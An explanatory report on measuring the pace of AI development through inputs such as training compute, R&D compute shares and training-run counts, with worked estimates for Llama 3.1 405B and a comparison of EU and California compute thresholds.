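# Measuring the pace of AI development by its inputs: compute, training runs and iteration cadence

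## Inputs and outputs as measures of AI progress

Researchers measure AI progress by outputs and inputs. An output metric describes what a finished model can do, usually by its score on a set of test questions. An input metric describes what went into building the model, such as computing power, training runs, research work and the time since the previous model. Most public discussion relies on outputs because anyone with access to a model can test it, while laboratories keep most of their inputs private. Two developments drew attention to inputs in 2026. Models began to exceed the range that the best-known output metrics can measure, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a voluntary slowdown by all the leading laboratories, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* recounts. Holding laboratories to a given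 pace would require an agreed way to measure it.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. To develop one, researchers first train many small models to test changes in the design, the data or the training method, and keep the changes that seem likely to work at full size. The laboratory then uses a large cluster of chips for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text and code. Much of the post-training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that led to good grades. Finally, the laboratory tests the model and either releases it or keeps it for internal use.

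In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gives much the same order from pretraining onwards. He adds that algorithmic progress can blur the line between the phases, which would complicate any stage-by-stage count.

Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total used to train one model. Development compute also includes experiments and failed runs.

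| Stage | Input metrics | Output metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Development compute; number of runs; research work by people and by AI | Scores of small trial models |
| Pretraining | Training compute; start and end dates of the run | Strictly none; the pretraining loss, the model's average error on unseen text, lies between input and output |
| Post-training | Further training compute; number of runs | Internal scores of successive versions |
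| Release | Time since the previous release | Public benchmark scores, Epoch Capabilities Index, time horizon |

A model can finish training months before the public can test it. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express, which drew on a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### Benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon

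A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks that the model gets right. Each one covers a narrow band of difficulty. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use that example to explain why they stitched many benchmarks together. Their model has one equation:

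score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The S-shaped function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, the predicted score is 73% when C is one unit above D and 95% when it is three units above. The curve flattens towards both ends.

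The researchers fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. This puts two models on the same scale even if they were never run on the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so the researchers set both by convention, using an easy benchmark called WinoGrande as the reference. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67).

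Epoch AI, the research organisation where three of them work, applies the method to current data and publishes the result, in different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, both without a confidence interval, so these two models presumably anchor the scale. If so, one original unit equals roughly 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year.

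A single number per model cannot show how its performance varies across tasks. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on a benchmark with images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

The ECI infers difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR bases it on how long tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of their successful completion times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as above, to the agent's success against task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

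A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, and is not even on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who already knows the code.

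The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of the time horizon from their capability scores with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). On their fitted line, a capability gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles every four to five months.

### Why outputs have become harder to use

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) illustrates this with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test from 2020. Random guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. A benchmark is saturated once all new models score within a few points of the ceiling, and it can then no longer distinguish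 a small improvement from a large one.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, went through the same cycle in 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Later that year, Ho and colleagues still ranked it among the most difficult benchmarks in their data, but cautioned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests because nearly all the scores lay on the flat bottom of the curve. In September 2026, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The first and last scores are based on different sets of questions, since the launch set had 50 problems and the corrected set of June 2026 has 43.

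A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, passes information to and from it, and manages its working memory. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve completely. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the Standard score for comparisons with other models. If a chart showed an older model's Standard score and a newer model's Provider Adapter score, much of the jump between them would come from the change of harness.

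Test budgets matter in a similar way. A METR review of capability metrics describes each agent by a curve of its score against the money, tokens or time used. A single score is enough if the curve levels off early, but if it keeps rising, a score means little without its budget. METR cites a case in which the UK's AI Security Institute capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, the agents succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon.

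The time horizon has no ceiling of 100%, but its confidence interval widens sharply when a model solves many of the longest tasks, because nothing then constrains the fitted curve from above. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task in the suite could have changed the estimate to eight hours or 20. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

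Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and it may be hard to find anyone willing to spend a month on it. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a further update in November 2026. It adds tasks with much longer estimated human times and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The 16-hour notice therefore describes the older suite. On the new suite, some capabilities still improve exponentially,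 but models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful.

How far these scores apply to real work is disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that models manage far shorter tasks in daily work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, so the two mainly disagree about how large the gap is and whether it is growing.

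### What inputs offer and what they lack

Input measures avoid most of these problems. A laboratory knows how much compute a training run used before it can test the finished model. A count of FLOP has no ceiling and uses a physical unit. A given number of operations is the same quantity in 2026 as in 2020, whereas the meaning of a percentage point on a benchmark depends on which questions it includes.

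A FLOP count gives no indication of what a model can do. Pretraining loss is closer to capability than compute is, but Pachocki concedes that even with loss, nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. The other difficulty is access to evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that when METR studied the pace of development at Anthropic in autumn 2026, the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

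A simple relation connects inputs to outputs. Let K be the compute that goes into a model and A the algorithmic efficiency, meaning how far each operation goes compared with a base year. Their product is the effective compute:

E = A × K, and capability rises with E.

Research raises A over time, and it uses people, AI systems and compute for experiments. If a laboratory triples K in a year and its researchers double A, effective compute grows sixfold. The formula is rough. It leaves out the compute used when people run the model, and nobody knows exactly how capability rises with E. But it shows why measuring compute alone can mislead. METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and The Indian Express quotes it as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

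It also matters which stage of training produces the gain. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Yet the company's models gained 33 points on the ECI between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2. This suggests, but does not prove, that much of the gain came from post-training.

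### Level, pace and acceleration

Arguments about whether AI is "speeding up" often go wrong because people compare different quantities. A metric's level is its value at one date, its pace is its change per year, and its acceleration is the change in that pace.

Suppose the best model scores 130 on some index at the end of one year, 140 a year later and 160 a year after that. The pace was 10 points in the first interval and 20 in the second, which is an acceleration of 10 points per year from one year to the next. Suppose also that each score has an independent error of 3 points either way, roughly the size of the intervals that Epoch AI reports for leading models of late 2025. That error hardly matters for a level of 160. But it produces an error of about 4 points in each year's pace and about 7 in the acceleration of 10, because the middle score enters the calculation twice.

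Analysts therefore need long series of data. Epoch AI concludes from several years of ECI scores that the pace of progress at the frontier rose by 90% in April 2024. It also sees a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon in October of the same year.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. A laboratory that uses 1, 3, 9 and 27 units of compute in successive years is accelerating on a linear scale, since it adds 2, then 6, then 18 units, but its pace is constant on a logarithmic scale, since it triples its compute every year. The logarithmic scale is the natural choice for compute but is harder to defend for outputs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from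 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models that improve at a steady rate would appear to progress quickly up to 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

Some errors in METR's data affect the estimated pace of progress less than the estimated time horizons. If every human time were too long by the same factor, all the horizons would shift together and the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling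 time itself.

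## Counting the compute that goes into a model

Researchers estimate training compute in two ways. They can calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. Few laboratories publish enough information to use both methods. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released in July 2024, which makes the model a good test of how closely the two estimates agree.

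### Estimating from parameters and data

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust every parameter afterwards takes about four more. Hence the usual rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its training. The paper reports 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost 50 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 2 model.

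Llama is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so analysts count only the active ones. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does this for the open models it compares. For example, training a model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is 20 times too high.

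The rule also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the text. Attention adds roughly 12 × layers × model width × sequence length operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and Meta did most of the pretraining on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so attention adds about 8% to the rule's count. NVIDIA uses an operation count per sequence in its benchmarking instructions for the same model that works out to 9% above the rule's.

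The rule's error is larger for small models. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, *UberWeb* uses the rule and gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on training families of models, lists 9.5 × 10²³, or 31% more. Attention probably explains most of the difference, since it would add about 27% at this model's dimensions. Anyone combining figures from several papers in one chart should check that the papers all used the same formula.

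### Estimating from chips and time

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions. Utilization is the share of peak speed used for operations the model needs. It stays well below 100% because chips have to wait for data from memory and from each other.

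For the first two quantities, Meta's model card, a copy of which appears in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips for the 405B model. That is equivalent to 16,384 chips, the largest number Meta used at once, running for 78 days. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and the Llama Team reports a utilization of 38% to 43%. At 40%:

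30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result varies from 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ across the reported range of utilization. The central figure is 16% higher than the one calculated from parameters and data.

Attention could account for about half of the gap, because the operations rule omits it while Meta's utilization figures seem to include it. Attention requires many more operations on sequences of 131,072 tokens, yet Meta's reported utilization falls only from 41% to 38%. It would have fallen much further if Meta had not counted attention. Adding NVIDIA's 9% for attention to the first estimate brings it to 4.1 × 10²⁵.

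Idle time could account for the rest. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining, and the Llama Team reports that more than 90% of the time went to useful training. If the chip-hours include the restarts but the utilization figure excludes them, the hardware estimate is up to 10% too high, and the corrected value could be as low as 4.0 × 10²⁵.

The gap has other possible explanations. Late in pretraining, Meta used about 800 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long texts, and it isn't clear whether the 15.6 trillion include them. If not, they add at least 5% to the estimate. The model card's hours may also cover post-training. There are more explanations than are needed to account for the gap, and nobody outside Meta can say how much each contributes. Even with an unusually open developer, outsiders can expect an uncertainty of about 10% to 20% at best.

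The uncertainty is far larger for a closed model. Epoch AI used the hardware method for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 because it had better evidence about the cluster and the dates than about the FLOP. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low estimates gives 86 million chip-hours, and multiplying the high ones gives 396 million. At Llama's utilization, that would be 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The extremes are unlikely, since both estimates would have to be off in the same direction, but the range is still too wide to detect a 50% increase from one model to the next.

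Number precision can also cause errors. An H100's peak speed doubles from its 16-bit rate to 1,979 trillion operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers. An analyst who assumes 16-bit training when the laboratory used 8-bit will get half the true FLOP, if utilization is the same. Lower precision also makes the FLOP count harder to interpret, because the count treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally even though 8-bit operations are less precise. A laboratory that moved all its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could report twice the FLOP next year with the same chips and hours.

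### What belongs in the count

Both methods give an answer for pretraining without much argument. The arguments begin with everything else that shapes the finished model.

Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate the model's attempts as well as to train on them. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on one takes six, but the model may generate more tokens than it trains on. Meta's post-training of Llama is an example, although it used a simpler procedure than reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the latest model typically generated 10 to 30 answers, and a second model picked the best one for training. With 20 answers of equal length, generation takes 40 operations per parameter for every six spent on training, so a count based on training tokens alone would miss 87% of the operations.

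The hardware method has a problem here, because chips run well below their peak when generating text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The inconsistency suggests that people outside the laboratories know little about the true figure. Utilization matters more as post-training grows, because an analyst who applied the pretraining figure to a long stretch of reinforcement learning could overstate its FLOP several times over.

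Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from, raises the same issue across two models. Suppose a 405-billion-parameter model writes 1 trillion tokens and a laboratory trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, while writing the data takes 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 17 times as much. A count that excludes the writing greatly understates the compute that went into the small model.

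Distillation goes one step further. Here a small "student" model learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger "teacher". *Scaling with Collapse* lists three figures for one such student, Google's Gemma 3 12B:

| What the count includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.34 × 10²⁴ |
| The above, plus running the teacher to get its predictions | 2.46 × 10²⁴ |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 5.80 × 10²⁴ |

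The last step adds almost exactly the compute that the same paper lists for training Gemma 3 27B, so that model is evidently the teacher. All three rows describe the same model with the same benchmark scores, yet the highest count is more than four times the lowest. The right count depends on the purpose. The highest is right for estimating what a newcomer would need to build this model from scratch. The middle one is right for adding up the compute Google used, because that total already includes the teacher's training as a separate entry.

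Fine-tuning, a further round of training on an existing model, carries the same risk of double counting. Epoch AI presumed that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models were built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and assumed that the additional training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base models. The total compute for o1 is then its base model's compute plus that of the additional training, but a sum over all of OpenAI's models should count the base model only once.

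Failed runs and experiments are the hardest to assign to a single model. To choose Llama's size, Meta trained a series of small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each. The largest of these used less than 0.03% as much compute as the final run, but a laboratory does many experiments, and some are far bigger. It's also unclear which model their compute should count toward. An experiment that reveals a better mix of training data benefits every later model, and so does a large failed run that the laboratory learns from. Most analysts therefore leave experiments out of training compute and count them for the laboratory as a whole.

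### How the EU and California decide

Legislators who set a compute threshold have had to settle some of these points. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that a model does so if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission explained how it interprets the Act in its July 2025 guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). The guidelines are not legally binding (European Commission, *General FAQ*), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

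According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must count all compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also updates the parameters, so it counts too. Experiments and abandoned runs seem not to count, since they don't change the parameters of the released model.

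Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that providers must add the original model's compute to the total for a distilled model. The same applies to quantized models, which are copies stored with less precise numbers. On that reading, a small model distilled from a teacher above 10²⁵ FLOP also exceeds the threshold for presumed systemic risk, even if its own training took little compute. A provider can still contest that presumption.

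BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* describes an annex that allows providers to estimate compute by tracking chip usage or by calculating operations from the model's architecture. Llama 3.1 405B is about four times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by either method. But for a model close to the threshold, a discrepancy like Llama's 16% could put it above the threshold by one method and below it by the other.

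The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports an indicative threshold: a company becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't know or estimate that figure and the original model counts as a systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ instead. For large models, this oddly sets a stricter limit for companies that don't know the original compute. Meta's paper gives the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, and a third of it is about 1.3 × 10²⁵, almost four times the fallback of 3.3 × 10²⁴.

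California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law's text, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by changing the number format. The count must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A model pretrained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed the threshold if its developer used more than 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations for reinforcement learning.

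| Component | EU guidelines (10²⁵) | SB 53 as enacted (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, by name |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes | No explicit rule |
| Training the original model behind a distilled one | Yes | No explicit rule |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | Apparently not | No explicit rule |

In practice, the two thresholds therefore differ by more than a factor of ten, because the same model can have a higher count under the EU's rules than under California's. Gemma 3 12B would count as 5.80 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the EU's approach but might count as only 1.34 × 10²⁴ under California's SB 53, although a court could decide that "material modifications" cover distillation. California may revise its definition, since its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027. The department must consider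 whether developers can tell before training begins whether the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. People also dispute whether compute is a sound basis for such rules.

### From one model to a whole laboratory

Training compute is a small part of what a leading laboratory uses. The best-known estimate, by Epoch AI, covers OpenAI in 2024 and is based on financial documents that investors had seen and journalists had reported on. They showed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running models for users) and $1 billion for research compute, which OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which made the actual research spending in 2024 $2 billion. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of R&D compute.

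It then estimated the final training run of each model released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. These came to about $500 million. Out of total compute spending of $6.8 billion, that leaves the following division:

| Use of compute, OpenAI 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other R&D | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
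| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The financial documents dated from September 2024, so the last quarter's spending was a projection. The table also leaves out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Assuming three years instead of two would make only a small difference. R&D compute would come to $6 billion, and final runs would fall from about 10% of it to about 8%.

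There are now two more cases to consider, which helps because one company in one year could be an exception. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026, and Denain and Wu compared it with the cost of training the companies' released models. To convert FLOP into money, they reversed the hardware method, dividing FLOP by peak speed and utilization to get chip-hours, then multiplying by a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible inputs to show how uncertain the result was.

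Final training runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, with an interval from 6% to 24%. Z.ai's true share may also be lower, because its disclosure covers only the computing it bought from outside suppliers.

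Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to devote more of their compute to final runs, because they can copy what already works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive. The broader finding is better supported: all three companies spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs, even though OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times the size of either of the others.

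These are shares of spending, and shares of FLOP would differ. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a long final run, because time is lost to crashes, debugging and gaps between jobs. If final runs account for 10% of spending and run at 40% utilization, while everything else runs at 20%, final runs make up 18% of the FLOP.

Training compute and development compute can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5 but probably took more compute to develop, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Development compute is usually the better measure of a laboratory's effort, but laboratories hardly ever publish it.

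### Anthropic's snapshot of July 2026

Anthropic released a small part of its own figures on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One of the three measurements it proposed was how a laboratory divides its compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic's stated reason is that a better view of how laboratories produce models would make it easier to correlate inputs such as compute with capabilities.

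Anthropic sampled the compute that went into AI R&D during a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026, and found that about 6% of it supported safety work. This category includes alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and evaluations. Within AI-driven R&D, where AI agents direct the work, the share was about 12%, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* also reports.

If safety work is 12% of the AI-driven part and 6% of the whole, then the AI-driven part can't be much more than half of the whole, even if it included all the compute used for safety. If people directed a fair amount of compute-heavy safety work themselves, the AI-driven part must be smaller.

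According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls the estimates conservative and concedes that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research relies more on people's expertise than on chips. A research area with 6% of the compute could therefore have a much larger share of the staff.

A single week can also be unrepresentative, because pretraining runs are large, come in bursts and all count toward the denominator. If a laboratory uses 100 units of R&D compute in a normal week, 6 of them for safety, and then starts a pretraining run that takes another 100, the safety share falls from 6% to 3% even though safety researchers have as much compute as before. A quarterly average would be steadier. A percentage also doesn't measure pace, since a laboratory could triple its R&D compute every year and report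 6% each time.

Two proposals from November 2026 would require much fuller accounts. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log all its compute in a database, recording the chip-hours, chip type, model and purpose of every job. A new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one, so the hours would need to be weighted before they were added up. They illustrate the result with an invented company in which capabilities R&D takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

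The hard part is deciding what counts as capabilities R&D. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer a deliberately broad definition, because they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let a company relabel its capabilities research as something else. They also think it matters little how activities that use very little compute are classified. That is sensible for a limit on compute, but it means that an experiment that used little compute would add little to the total, even if its result was valuable.

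### What outsiders can see

Without such accounts, outsiders start with what they know most about, the total supply of chips. Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* reports that the total capacity of AI chips from the main designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. NVIDIA's chips make up more than 60% of that capacity, and Google's and Amazon's make up most of the rest. The estimate draws on revenues, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports. Its data go back to 2022 for NVIDIA and Google, but only to 2024 for the other companies. Unless the estimators corrected for this, some of the growth may come from the addition of companies to the data.

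Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses outside the leading laboratories, which makes world capacity a poor proxy for what they use. Its author admits to having no great estimate for any one of the five best-equipped developers. Analysts can estimate how many chips a developer has by dividing the total power capacity of its data centers, which OpenAI has disclosed, by the power each chip needs. The laboratories' share of world compute matters for forecasts because their compute can grow faster than the world's stock of chips only while that share is small. After that, sustaining the faster growth would require the whole industry to build faster, and Epoch AI points out that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

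Ownership of a cluster is weak evidence of who uses it. SpaceX, whose AI arm probably ranked fifth among the leading laboratories in compute in late 2025, has since begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Someone who identified SpaceX's data centers on satellite images and attributed all their compute to its own models would overestimate SpaceX's compute and underestimate Anthropic's and Google's. Epoch AI keeps data on more than 500 clusters and supercomputers, but the size of a site does not show which model ran on it or for how long.

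The same page on chip users puts OpenAI's commitment for compute in 2026 at roughly $50 billion, about triple its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion in 2025, against $6.8 billion the year before. Total compute spending would have grown about 2.5-fold in 2025, while the projected R&D part grew only 1.8-fold. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sources at different times. It suggests that serving users took a growing share, and that using a laboratory's total spending to measure its research effort overstates how fast that effort is growing. Chip prices and efficiency also change, so the FLOP a laboratory buys do not grow at the same rate as its spending.

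Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The operations method requires the first two, and the third is one of the four quantities in the hardware method. The index adds that training compute has continued to rise and that outsiders can estimate it independently. But no public estimate for the closed models of 2026 is nearly as precise as the Llama figures. Analysts have to guess the cluster, the dates and the utilization, as they did for GPT-4.5, and also how much reinforcement learning came afterwards.

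## Counting training runs and measuring iteration cadence

A compute total doesn't show how a laboratory divided its compute. A laboratory could use 10²⁷ FLOP to train one model or to run 10,000 experiments of 10²³ FLOP each, and it would learn very different things. Two other input metrics, the number of training runs and the time between them, cover this division. Both have measurement problems, though they look easier to measure than FLOP. The number of runs can vary several hundredfold depending on the definition of a run, and the dates that outsiders can see are often the least useful.

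### What counts as one run

Large training jobs rarely finish without interruption. Software periodically saves a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint, and after a fault engineers restart from the latest one. If every restart counted as a new run, the 466 interruptions in Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining would produce up to 467 runs for one model, and a laboratory with faulty chips would look busier than one with reliable chips.

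It makes more sense to define a run by its plan. A run begins when a laboratory starts to update a model's parameters under a set plan and ends when the laboratory completes or abandons that plan. A restart continues the same run, but if researchers return to a checkpoint and continue with an unplanned design, they begin a new one. Planned changes don't start a new run, so Meta's switch to much longer texts late in Llama's pretraining belongs to the same run.

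Experiments also inflate the count. In an ablation, researchers train a small model with and without an ingredient to see what it contributes, so each comparison takes at least two runs. To predict how a large model will perform, they train a series of small models of increasing size, fit a curve to the results and extend it, which can take dozens of runs. Fine-tunes have the opposite problem, because one may use less than a hundredth of the original model's compute and still produce a model that users regard as new.

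An invented laboratory shows how much the rule matters. The table applies three rules to one year of its work:

| Work done | Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | Runs that yield a deployed model | All experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 ablation runs of about 10²³ FLOP each | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| 40 small runs to predict the large one | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 large run, abandoned after 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 completed pretraining run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 | 0 | 1 |
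| 12 fine-tunes of about 10²⁴ FLOP each, 3 of them deployed | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 654 |

The pretraining run counts as zero in the third column because users get the fine-tuned versions, and counting both would count the same model twice. The threshold column uses only each run's own compute, whereas the EU and California add the compute from later training to that of the original run. By their method, all 12 fine-tunes exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and the column's total rises from 2 to 14.

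The three totals also depend on different decisions. If the laboratory does twice as many ablation runs next year, the count of experiments rises from 654 to 1,254 and the other two stay the same. If it deploys all 12 fine-tunes, the count of deployed models quadruples without any additional training.

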